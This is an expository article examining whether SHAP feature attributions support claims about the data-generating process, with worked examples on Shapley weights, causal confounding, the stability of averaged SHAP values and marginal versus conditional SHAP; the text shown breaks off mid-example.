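# Can SHAP feature attributions explain the process behind the data?

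## What is a SHAP value, and what kinds of claim are built on it?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining the output of a predictive model. For a single prediction, it gives each input a number, called its SHAP value, and these values add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. The rule for dividing the difference comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to share a joint gain among players. Data scientists use SHAP to check and debug their models. Researchers also use it to learn about their subject. They fit a model, see which inputs receive the largest SHAP values, and draw conclusions about what influences the outcome. Whether those conclusions follow depends on what SHAP values measure.

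### Shapley's formula

Suppose a researcher has recorded $M$ features (input variables) and an outcome $Y$ for many cases, and has fitted a model $f$ that predicts $Y$ from the features. For one particular case, with feature values $x$, the model returns $f(x)$. The SHAP value of feature $i$ for that case is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

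Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ runs over every subset of $N$ that leaves out feature $i$, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are available. The term in square brackets is therefore the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ is added to $S$.

If the features of the case are revealed one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, as MathWorld's *Shapley Value* explains. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one member, and 1/3 for the set with two. So $\phi_i$ is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

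Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so a value function must fill in the features outside $S$. It can do this in more than one way, and the choice can change the SHAP values when features are correlated.

With no features available, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction $E[f(X)]$, which serves as the baseline. With all of them available, $v(N)$ is simply $f(x)$. The SHAP values bridge the two exactly:

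$$f(x) = E[f(X)] + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

In any single order, each step begins where the previous one ended, so the intermediate values cancel and the steps sum to $f(x)$ minus the baseline. Averaging over orders preserves that sum. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, point out that a weighted average, in which some orders count more than others, also preserves it. Adding up correctly is therefore a weak test of an attribution method, because many ways of dividing the credit pass it.

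### One prediction by hand

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a toy model of disease risk with two yes-or-no features, fever and cough. The model returns 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average prediction is 80/4 = 20.

Take a patient who has both. If only the fever is available, the patient is as likely as not to have a cough, and the expected prediction is halfway between 80 and 0, which is 40. The same holds if only the cough is available. There are two orders in which to add the features:

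| Order | Credit to fever | Credit to cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 | 60 |
| Cough, then fever | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 60 |
| Average (the SHAP values) | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Each symptom gets 30, and 20 + 30 + 30 = 80, as it should. But if we change fever to "no" for this patient and leave the cough alone, the model's output falls from 80 to 0, a drop of 80 rather than 30. Even as a description of the model, a SHAP value is a share of credit, which can differ greatly from the effect of changing one input.

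Lundberg and colleagues showed this model to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most common answer was an equal split. This is some evidence that the rule matches people's sense of fair credit, but only in a very simple case.

A second version of the model gives a better argument for the rule. It adds 10 points whenever the patient has a cough, so the output is 90 with both symptoms, 10 with cough alone and 0 otherwise. The baseline is now 25. The expected prediction is 45 given only that the patient has a fever, and 50 given only that the patient has a cough. Averaging over both orders again gives fever (20 + 40)/2 = 30 and cough (45 + 25)/2 = 35. Cough's share has gone up, in line with the model's greater reliance on it.

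An earlier method for decision trees, called the Saabas method after its inventor, fails here. A decision tree is a model that splits the cases by one feature after another, and the Saabas method credits features only in the order in which the tree splits on them. The first tree splits on fever first, so cough gets 40. The second splits on cough first, so cough gets 25. Cough's credit falls even though the second model depends on it more. SHAP avoids this by averaging over all orders.

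For a linear model the sum collapses to something short. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that if the features are independent and feature $i$ has coefficient $w_i$, then

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[X_i])$$

Suppose a model predicts blood pressure and adds half a point per year of age, in a sample with an average age of 50. Age gets a SHAP value of +10 for a 70-year-old, −10 for a 30-year-old and zero for a 50-year-old, although the model uses age in the same way for all three. If the researcher recomputed the values against a sample of pensioners, the 70-year-old's value would shrink or change sign even though the model hadn't changed. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this behaviour on the grounds that the aim is to explain a deviation from the average, and a feature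 at its average contributes nothing to that deviation. This seems right, but it means that a SHAP value measures a feature's contribution relative to a comparison group, and its meaning depends on which group is used.

### What the uniqueness theorem establishes

People often justify SHAP by a theorem that Shapley's formula is the only one with certain desirable properties. Lundberg and Lee prove a version for additive feature attribution methods, which explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. Their first property, local accuracy, is the summing-up rule above. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case being explained gets no credit. Consistency, which the Saabas method lacked in the fever example, means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, the feature's credit does not fall.

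The mathematics is older than SHAP. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists Shapley's original axioms: efficiency (the full payoff is divided among the players, and a player who adds nothing gets nothing), symmetry (relabelling the players does not change what they get) and linearity (the value of two games added together is the sum of their values). *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) showed that a single monotonicity condition can replace linearity, and Lundberg and Lee's consistency property is based on that result.

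All of these theorems take the value function $v$ as given. They determine how to divide the credit once someone has decided how to define the expected prediction for every subset of features, but not how to make that decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in this family of methods. The axioms also don't involve the outcome $Y$, so attributions for a model trained on random numbers could satisfy all of them.

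### Where the method came from

Shapley published the value in 1953, in a paper on games in which players can form coalitions. Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrates its purpose with traders who own either a right glove or a left glove. A pair is worth one dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. With two right gloves and one left, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. Shapley describes the value as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To apply it to a model, one treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

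Lundberg and Lee list three earlier methods that applied Shapley's equations to predictive models, one of which required retraining the model for every subset of features. Their contribution was to show that six existing explanation methods, some with no obvious link to game theory, shared the same additive form. They also showed how to use a weighted linear regression to estimate SHAP values for any model.

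SHAP values were still hard to compute, because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and 30 features already give more than a billion. The 2018 paper introduced a fast algorithm for tree ensembles, models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. The algorithm follows all the subsets down each tree at once and counts how many reach each leaf. For $M$ features and $T$ trees, each with at most $L$ leaves and $D$ levels of splits, the direct calculation takes time that grows like $TL \cdot 2^M$. The new algorithm's time grows like $TL \cdot D^2$, which is no longer exponential in the number of features. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain.

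Faster computation changed how people used the method. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) computed values for whole medical datasets, including one with 14,407 people, 79 features and death over twenty years of follow-up as the outcome. The paper estimated that, for its kidney disease data, a general-purpose method would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute the basic values and over three years to compute the values for interactions between pairs of features. When every case in a dataset can be explained quickly, it is natural to summarise the results as a ranking of features, and a ranking of risk factors for death looks very much like a medical finding.

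### Causal graphs, and setting versus observing

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, explains that each variable is a function of the variables with arrows into it, plus some random variation. A graph can include variables that nobody has measured. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, often a bold one, because it rules out any direct effect. Dillon and colleagues note that outside simulations the true graph is unknown, and researchers have to argue for theirs from knowledge of the subject.

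The features a model uses need not cause the outcome it predicts. For example, a model may predict a disease from fever and cough, even though the disease causes those symptoms.

Two examples from Heskes and colleagues use nearly the same variables and show how much depends on the graph. In the first, season affects both temperature and hotel occupancy, so season is a confounder, a common cause of a feature (temperature) and an outcome (occupancy). In the second, season affects temperature, which affects how many people rent bicycles, so temperature is a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome.

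The hotel case shows the difference between observing a variable and setting it. In an invented example, half the days are in summer and half in winter, and hotels are 90% full in summer and 50% full in winter, whatever the weather. Four in five summer days are warm, compared with one in five winter days. A warm day therefore has an 80% chance of being in summer, and its expected occupancy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. The same calculation gives 58% for a cold day. If someone could warm the town artificially on days chosen at random, half of those days would be in summer and half in winter, so expected occupancy would be 70%. It would also be 70% if they cooled the town instead. Occupancy is therefore 24 percentage points higher on days observed to be warm than on cold ones, even though temperature has no causal effect on it.

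The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this. $E[Y \mid X=x]$ is the average outcome among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$, and $E[Y \mid do(X=x)]$ is the average outcome if someone sets $X$ to $x$. When $Z$ is the only confounder, and one has measured it, the two are

$$E[Y \mid X=x] = \sum_z E[Y \mid x, z]\,P(z \mid x)$$

$$E[Y \mid do(X=x)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid x, z]\,P(z)$$

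The two lines differ only in the last factor. Observing $X$ gives information about $Z$, so the first line weights the seasons by how likely each is on a warm day. Setting $X$ doesn't change $Z$, so the second line weights the seasons by their overall probabilities. The second line can also be used to estimate a causal effect from observational data, provided that $Z$ covers everything that confounds $X$ and $Y$.

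Mediators need different handling. Holding the season fixed removes the misleading association between temperature and hotel occupancy. In the bicycle example, however, the season acts through temperature, so an analyst who held temperature fixed could conclude that the season makes no difference to bicycle rentals. That would be correct about the season's direct effect, which excludes its influence through temperature, but wrong about its total effect.

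A collider is a variable that two others both cause. For example, a car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. These faults are largely unrelated among cars in general, but they are strongly associated among cars that will not start, because if the tank is full, the battery is probably flat. Holding the collider fixed creates this association even though neither fault affects the other and they share no cause. An analyst can do this by including the collider as a feature, or unknowingly by using a dataset that contains only cars towed to a garage.

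### Four kinds of claim

The literature on SHAP has been ambiguous from the start about what the method is for. SHAP's documentation describes it as a way to explain the output of a machine learning model. Lundberg and Lee go further in their opening paragraph, writing that interpreting a model "supports understanding of the process being modeled", among other benefits. In the 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues wrote that in medicine the patterns a model uncovers often matter more than how well it predicts. The word "effect" adds to the ambiguity, because this literature uses it for a feature's influence on the model's output. Janzing and colleagues treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, but warn that this is a fact about a technical system, separate from any causal relation between the features outside the computer.

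Suppose a model predicts hours of sleep from body weight, age and a few other features, and for one man the SHAP value of weight is −0.4 hours. People might base four kinds of claim on numbers like this, each committing them to more about the world than the last.

The most modest kind of claim is about the model. An example is that weight contributes −0.4 hours to the difference between the model's sleep prediction for this man and the baseline. This claim depends on $f$, the man's data, the comparison sample and the value function. Anyone who has these can recompute the contribution, and the claim remains true even if the model predicts sleep badly. A ranking of features by their average SHAP values is also a claim of this kind when the researcher presents it as a description of the model.

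A claim about statistical association describes the population that the sample came from, for example that heavier people in it sleep less on average. This claim is about $Y$ itself, so it could be false even if the researcher has described the model perfectly, because the model may fit poorly or the sample may be unusual. The claim also has two versions that are easy to confuse. One compares heavier people with lighter people overall, and the other compares people who differ in weight but are alike in the other features. The two comparisons can give very different results. In the hotel example, hotels were much fuller on warm days overall, but no fuller on warm days within a season.

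A claim about a causal effect concerns what would happen under a change, for example that people would sleep longer on average if they lost weight. In Pearl's notation, this is a claim about $E[Y \mid do(X=x)]$, and associations alone do not generally settle it. Heskes and colleagues give four causal models of the same two features: the first feature causes the second, the second causes the first, a hidden variable causes both, or each influences the other. All four produce the same joint distribution of the features, so more observational data on those two features would not tell the models apart, but an experiment that set one feature and measured the other could. Dillon and colleagues distinguish prediction, which only requires the model's output to be close to $Y$ in data resembling the training data, from deciding what to change, which requires knowing how $Y$ responds to an intervention.

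A claim about mechanism adds the parts and steps by which the cause produces its effect. Extra weight might disturb sleep because tissue around the throat narrows the airway, so that breathing stops for some seconds and the sleeper wakes, many times a night. Or the weight might make the joints ache, and the pain wakes people. Both explanations could yield the same average effect of weight on sleep, so even a perfect estimate of that effect would not show which is right. But a device that keeps the airway open should restore sleep if the first is right and do little if the second is. In psychology, the parts of a proposed mechanism are usually constructs, attributes such as anxiety that researchers can measure only through indicators like answers to a questionnaire. A claim that anxiety keeps people awake by making them ruminate therefore depends both on the causal steps and on whether the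 questionnaire items measure anxiety and rumination.

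## What do averaged SHAP values say about a model, and how stable are they?

Researchers who want to describe a whole model compute SHAP values for many cases and then summarise them. The usual summary for feature $i$ is the mean absolute SHAP value,

$$\bar\phi_i = E\,|\phi_i(X)|$$

which is the average size of the feature's contribution, whatever its direction. Without the absolute value, positive and negative contributions would cancel. In the blood pressure example, the signed values for age average zero over the comparison sample, even though the model depends on age.

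### Three plots and what they leave out

A SHAP bar plot has one bar per feature, with length $\bar\phi_i$ and the longest bar at the top. The plot doesn't show the direction of the contributions or how they vary between cases. A feature that moves every prediction by 0.4, up or down, has almost the same bar length as one that moves one prediction in a hundred by 20 and the rest by 0.2.

The beeswarm plot shows some of the detail that averaging hides. Each feature has a row, with one dot for each case. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows how low or high the feature's value is. If the dots for older people lie to the right, the model's predictions rise with age. But a reader cannot follow one person from row to row, and colour gives only a rough idea of the feature's value.

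A scatter plot shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, which makes thresholds and U-shapes visible. If the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, the dots lie on one curve, at least for marginal SHAP, which fills in unknown features from their overall distribution. Vertical scatter around the curve comes from interactions, but the plot doesn't show which other feature is responsible unless the analyst colours the dots by that feature.

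Suppose a model predicts reaction speed from coffee drinking and from whether someone is a morning or an evening type. It predicts one point above average for morning types who drink coffee and evening types who don't, and one point below average for everyone else. All four groups are equally common. Knowing only whether someone drinks coffee leaves the prediction at the average, so coffee contributes 0 when it is added first and ±1 when it is added second. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives coffee a value of +0.5 for half of the coffee drinkers and −0.5 for the other half, and likewise for non-drinkers. Coffee's bar, which shows its mean absolute SHAP value, therefore has length 0.5, but coffee has no general direction of effect because drinking it raises the prediction for morning types and lowers it equally for evening types.

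### Slope times spread

In a linear model one can work out exactly what the bar measures. Let $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$. Under marginal SHAP, each unknown feature enters at its average, so the expected prediction is

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j E[X_j]$$

Adding feature $i$ to $S$ swaps $w_i E[X_i]$ for $w_i x_i$. The change is $w_i(x_i - E[X_i])$ whichever features are already in $S$, so the average over all orders is the same number. Lundberg and Lee stated this formula for independent features, but with marginal SHAP it also holds for correlated ones. Taking absolute values and averaging gives

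$$\bar\phi_i = |w_i| \; E\,\bigl|X_i - E[X_i]\bigr|$$

The bar is the slope multiplied by the feature's average distance from its mean. For a normally distributed feature with standard deviation $\sigma$, that distance is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. A feature with slope 1 and standard deviation 10 has a bar of about 8, and one with slope 5 and standard deviation 1 has a bar of about 4. The first feature's bar is twice as long, although a one-unit change in the second moves the prediction five times as far.

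Multiplying by the spread has the advantage that switching from kilograms to grams leaves the bar unchanged, but it also makes the bar depend on who is in the sample. In a sample where the first feature had a standard deviation of 2, its bar would shrink from 8 to 1.6 and fall below the second feature's, even though the model was the same. When all the features are normally distributed, the ranking matches that of standardised regression coefficients, which also depend on the sample.

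The choice of average can also change how features rank. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) names the mean absolute value and the mean squared value as the two most common summaries. For a yes-or-no feature present in 1% of cases with a coefficient of 20, the mean absolute value is 0.40 and the mean squared value is 3.96. For a normally distributed feature with slope 1 and standard deviation 1, they are 0.80 and 1, so the normally distributed feature ranks first by mean absolute value but second by mean squared value.

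### Reliance on a feature and gains in accuracy

A long bar means that a feature moves the model's predictions a lot, but not necessarily that it improves them, because the calculation does not use the outcome $Y$.

If a normally distributed feature has standard deviation 1 and a true slope of 1, a model with slope 1 has an averaged SHAP value of 0.8 and no avoidable error. An overfitted model with slope 2 relies on the feature twice as much, so its averaged value is 1.6. Its avoidable mean squared error is $(2-1)^2 = 1$, the same as for a model that ignores the feature and uses the feature's mean instead.

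Other methods measure how much each feature contributes to accuracy. Whitehouse and colleagues mention two, SAGE and SPVIM, that keep Shapley's formula but change the value function to a measure of how well a model can predict the outcome using only the features in $S$. A feature's credit is then, for example, a share of the explained variance instead of a share of a prediction.

There is fairly good evidence that SHAP rankings identify features that models rely on. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether medical supplies travelled by air or by land and sea. When they replaced the five top-ranked features with their averages, the predicted probabilities moved by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five features chosen at random. No real shipment has the average value of a yes-or-no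 feature, so they also tried replacing features with random draws from the data. This moved the probabilities by 19.3 points for the top-ranked features and 5.9 for the randomly chosen ones. However, randomly chosen features are a weak baseline here, because 38 of the 47 features were indicators for destination countries, and fourteen of those countries had fewer than 20 shipments each.

### A feature with zero SHAP values that the model still uses

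Dropping a feature because its bar is short, as many researchers do, can be a mistake even when the bar has length zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) proved this in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, using a linear program to construct a function on a ring-shaped set of data points. The table shows a smaller example that is easy to check by hand. It gives a model's prediction for each combination of two features, and real cases occur only in the four bold cells, equally often.

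| | Feature 2 = −1 | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = −1 | 3 | **−1** | 3 |
| Feature 1 = 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| Feature 1 = 1 | −3 | **1** | −3 |

In every real case, the prediction equals feature 1. Suppose feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0. The baseline is 0. If only feature 1 is known, marginal SHAP fills in feature 2 with −1, 0 and 1 in proportions ¼, ½ and ¼, so the expected prediction is ¼(−3) + ½(1) + ¼(−3) = −1. If only feature 2 is known, the expected prediction is 0. Feature 1 therefore contributes −1 when it is added first and +1 when it is added second. These average to zero, so the whole prediction is attributed to feature 2. Feature 1's SHAP value is also zero in the other three cases, so its bar has length 0, while feature 2's bar has length 0.5.

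The problem comes from the corner cells, where marginal SHAP evaluates the model on feature combinations that never occur. The predictions there can offset the predictions for combinations that do occur. An ordinary model is unlikely to produce such a perfect cancellation, but partial cancellation is quite possible because the training data don't constrain the model's predictions where there are no data.

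Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately and averaging the SHAP values over the shuffled rows. In the example, the average then includes the corners, and feature 1's bar rises from 0 to 0.5. They prove that a feature's marginal SHAP values are zero at every point the shuffling could produce if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature anywhere among those points.

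Their guarantee for small but non-zero bars is looser. Suppose that predictions lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and one feature's averaged value on the shuffled data is at most $\epsilon$. Then the mean squared difference between the model and some function that does not use the feature is less than $d^2\epsilon$. With ten features and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that bound is 0.1. Since a constant prediction of 0.5 has a mean squared difference from the model of at most 0.25, the bound is informative only for very short bars. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say there are better methods for eliminating features.

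### Inferring how the model responds to a change

A feature can have a positive SHAP value even when slightly increasing it would lower the prediction. Suppose a model predicts loan approval from income alone. The SHAP value of an applicant's income is then $f(x) - E[f(X)]$, the prediction for that applicant minus the average prediction. If predictions peak at a middling income and the applicant earns just above that, the SHAP value is positive, but a slightly higher income would lower the prediction.

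*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turned this observation into a general theorem that applies to every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP. Completeness is the summing-up rule. Linearity, in the paper's sense, means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

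A user wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows when one feature varies near $x$, such as rising or falling. The proof takes any two candidate behaviours and constructs two models that follow them near $x$. It then adjusts the models away from $x$ until both give the feature the same attribution. A user who sees only the attribution cannot tell the two apart, so for any rule the user might follow,

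$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where the two terms are the worst-case rates of correct answers for models with each behaviour. Tossing a coin does as well. The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, and it exempts linear models. In a linear model, dividing the SHAP value by $x_i - E[X_i]$ recovers the slope exactly.

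Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity do not make an attribution informative about local behaviour. Later papers have misreported this result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP, for example, has both properties.

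They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether SHAP values predicted the effect of small changes to a feature. Performance was close to chance in almost every test, while simpler methods such as the model's gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets. This is partly because they predicted that raising a feature would raise the prediction if its SHAP value exceeded a threshold, a rule they had found in applied work. The rule fails even for a linear model, where a positive SHAP value for a below-average feature value means that the slope is negative, so raising the feature lowers the prediction. The experiment is good evidence against a common practice, but weaker evidence that SHAP values contain no usable information.

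The theorem covers what a user can infer from the attribution at a single point. A scatter plot of many SHAP values gives more information, and for a model without interactions it shows the shape of $f$ exactly. With interactions, the plot mixes a feature's own effect with its interactions with other features. In either case, someone with access to the model can change the input and look at the output, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They calculate that, in one setting with ten features, about 20,000 model evaluations would be enough to detect over 90% of the models that respond noticeably to a small change, with no false alarms.

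### Noise in the calculation

In practice, both the fitted model and its SHAP values vary from run to run. Much SHAP software estimates the values from a limited set of background cases, which supply the filled-in features. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the case fixed and redrew 100 background cases five times. For one loan that a model refused with high confidence, two runs had none of their top three features in common.

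How often this happens varies widely. For one type of neural network, the leading feature kept its place in 96–97% of runs on two small datasets. On a credit dataset with 45,000 records, the leading feature differed between two runs 43% of the time. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did on small datasets, but less on large ones.

These figures concern single predictions. Averaging over many cases should cancel some of the noise, but not the error from using the same unrepresentative background for every case. A popular shortcut is to replace the background with a few cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues found that this made SHAP values much more consistent across repeated runs but often moved them further from the values based on the full training data, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the values are right.

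### Confidence intervals for a bar

The simplest way to put an error bar on $\bar\phi_i$ is to hold the model fixed and resample the cases. This error bar reflects variation in which cases are averaged over, but it ignores how the model itself would change if it were trained on a different sample.

Whitehouse and colleagues define SHAP values for the true regression function $\mu_0(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, the best possible prediction from the features, and construct confidence intervals for the mean absolute value of these SHAP values. This mean is a property of the population and does not depend on which model someone fits.

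Fitting a model and averaging its absolute SHAP values gives a biased estimate of this target. Suppose a linear regression has 400 cases, noise with standard deviation 1, and an independent normal feature with standard deviation 1 and a true slope of zero. The standard error of the slope is 0.05, so the estimated slope has an average absolute value of about 0.04, and the feature's mean absolute SHAP value averages about 0.03. The correct value is zero, but a mean of absolute values can't be negative, so any error in the slope makes the feature look important. The order of the short bars at the bottom of a plot may therefore reflect little more than random error.

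The simple average generally gives valid intervals only if the error of the fitted regression shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the sample size $n$, which even simple models don't achieve. Whitehouse and colleagues add one correction for errors in the estimated SHAP values and another for errors in the regression, chosen so that small errors cancel. This lets them use flexible models whose error shrinks more slowly. The absolute value also causes a problem because it has a kink at zero, so they replace $|u|$ with the smooth function $|u|\tanh(\beta|u|)$ and increase $\beta$ as the sample grows.

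Their method assumes that any mix of one person's values for some features and another person's values for the rest could occur in the population. The table with the four bold cells violates this assumption, and so does any dataset in which one feature is calculated from others.

Two other proposals from 2026 focus less on formal inference. *RoSHAP* (2026) argues for examining the whole distribution of a feature's SHAP scores over samples and resamples instead of an average. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) adds a few imaginary cases to the leaves of a decision tree and computes how much the SHAP values could change, which gives a range without retraining.

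### Refitting the same kind of model

Some feature rankings barely change when a researcher retrains the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), which uses data from elite football leagues, reports average rank correlations between training runs of 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Balfaqih and Arief refitted their freight models twenty times, each time with a new split into training and test data. Over all 47 features, the linear model had the most stable ranking, with an average correlation of 0.917, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree ensembles. The tree ensembles' top features were stable, however. The number of features that two top-five lists shared, divided by the number that appeared in either, averaged 0.80 and 0.76, which means that the lists usually had four or five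 features in common. For a baseline neural network the average was 0.38, or between two and three in common. The trees' overall correlation was low because dozens of unimportant features changed places, which matters little to someone who reads only the top of the plot.

Refitting a model destabilises its averaged SHAP values most when features are correlated. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examined an ensemble of models for data from Framingham, a long-running study of heart disease. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors in one of the models but ranked at the bottom in some others.

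Caraker and colleagues explain how this happens in gradient boosting, which builds each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If two features are near-duplicates, whichever one the first tree happens to use accounts for most of their shared signal, so later trees gain little from using the other. In an idealised version with correlation $\rho$, the first feature's importance is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, or about 5 times when $\rho = 0.9$. A different random seed can reverse which feature is ranked higher. Random forests build their trees independently, and they divide importance more evenly between the two features.

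The paper's main theorem has a computer-checked proof. If some good models rank feature A above feature B and others rank B above A, no single ranking can order the two features, match every model and stay the same from model to model. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It recommends averaging the importances over at least 25 refitted models and reporting a tie when the remaining difference is within the noise. The averaged ranking is more stable, but it describes the training procedure more than any one model.

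### Equally accurate models that disagree

Changing the type of model can alter a ranking as well. In *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods*, Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2023) predicted the sex of 2,000 people in UK Biobank, a large health study, from nine heart measurements. They fitted five types of model, all with an accuracy of about 0.84, and obtained five different SHAP rankings. The mass of the left ventricle came first in every model, but the volume of the right ventricle after contraction came second in the decision tree and the random forest, third in the boosted trees, and eighth in logistic regression and the support vector classifier.

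The definitions of the measurements explain much of this. For each ventricle, the features included the volume before contraction, the volume after it, the difference between the two, and that difference as a fraction of the first volume. Any two of these four determine the others, so models can get almost the same information from different features. A feature's score is low when the fitted model makes little use of it, and redundancy is one possible reason. Salih and colleagues suggest that a redundant feature scores low because it does not improve the model's performance, although strictly SHAP does not measure performance.

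When four principal components, which are uncorrelated mixtures of the nine measurements, replaced those measurements as inputs, four of the five models produced the same ranking, and the decision tree only swapped the last two places. However, the ranking is now of mixtures, which are harder to interpret than a measurement such as the volume of a ventricle.

The study reports one ranking for each type of model, so some of the differences among lower-ranked features may be ordinary refitting noise. With 400 people in the test set, an accuracy of 0.84 has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so the models may not have been equally good. But Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*. They fitted four models of comparable accuracy to data on heart attacks, and body mass index ranged from third to tenth among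 ten features.

In the freight study, the top-five lists of any two models shared about three features on average, and the least similar pair shared only one. SHAP gave much of the credit to the destination country in the linear model and the smaller neural networks, but favoured the quantity, price, weight and value of the goods in the largest network and the tree ensembles. The latter models were also more accurate, by up to 3.5 percentage points, which was a reason to prefer them. Differences in accuracy can sometimes narrow the choice of models before anyone compares explanations.

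Statisticians call the existence of many different but similarly accurate models the Rashomon effect. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed reporting a feature's lowest and highest importance among all models in a class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. They measure importance by how much shuffling the feature's values increases a model's error, but the same approach can be used with averaged SHAP values.

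In a linear example, two normal features have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and the outcome is their sum plus noise. The best model gives both a slope of 1, so both bars (mean absolute SHAP values) are 0.8. A model that gives the first a slope of 2 and ignores the second has bars of 1.6 and 0, and its mean squared error is higher by $2(1 - 0.95) = 0.1$. If the best model explains 50% of the variance, this one explains 48.7%. Among all linear models with an error within 0.1 of the best, the first feature's bar can be anything from 0 to about 1.6. If the features were uncorrelated, the same margin would limit the bar to between 0.55 and 1.05.

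The data in this example barely constrain how the total is divided between the two features, but they do determine the total. If the researcher adds the two SHAP values for each person before taking absolute values, the combined bar is 1.58 in the best model and 1.60 in the lopsided one. When features overlap heavily, the bar for a group is much more stable than the bars for its members. In a study of access to safe drinking water, one of the applications that Bhattacharjee and colleagues list, Greenwood and colleagues reported averaged SHAP values for five groups of features.

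## Does "interventional" SHAP measure the effect of an intervention?

"Interventional" SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, measures how a model's output changes when someone overwrites some of its inputs. This usually differs from how the outcome would change if someone changed the corresponding features in the world. Marginal and conditional SHAP are the two main ways to fill in features that a value function treats as unknown. When features are correlated, the two methods can give quite different numbers for the same model and case.

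Let $x_S$ be the values of the known features, and let $X_{\bar S}$ be the remaining features, which vary from case to case. The two value functions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The marginal average is taken over the unknown features as they occur in the whole population, while the conditional average is taken over them as they occur among cases that share the known values. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, uses the example of age and possession of a driving licence. Suppose we know only that a person is 12 years old. The marginal average includes 12-year-olds with licences, in the same proportion as licence holders in the population. The conditional average includes only 12-year-olds as they actually occur, without licences. If the features were independent,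 the two averages would be equal.

### Two features that always agree

Janzing and colleagues compare the versions in a very small example. Two features take the values 0 and 1, always agree with each other, and are equally often 0 and 1. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores feature 2. For a case where both features are 1, the expected predictions are:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
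|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

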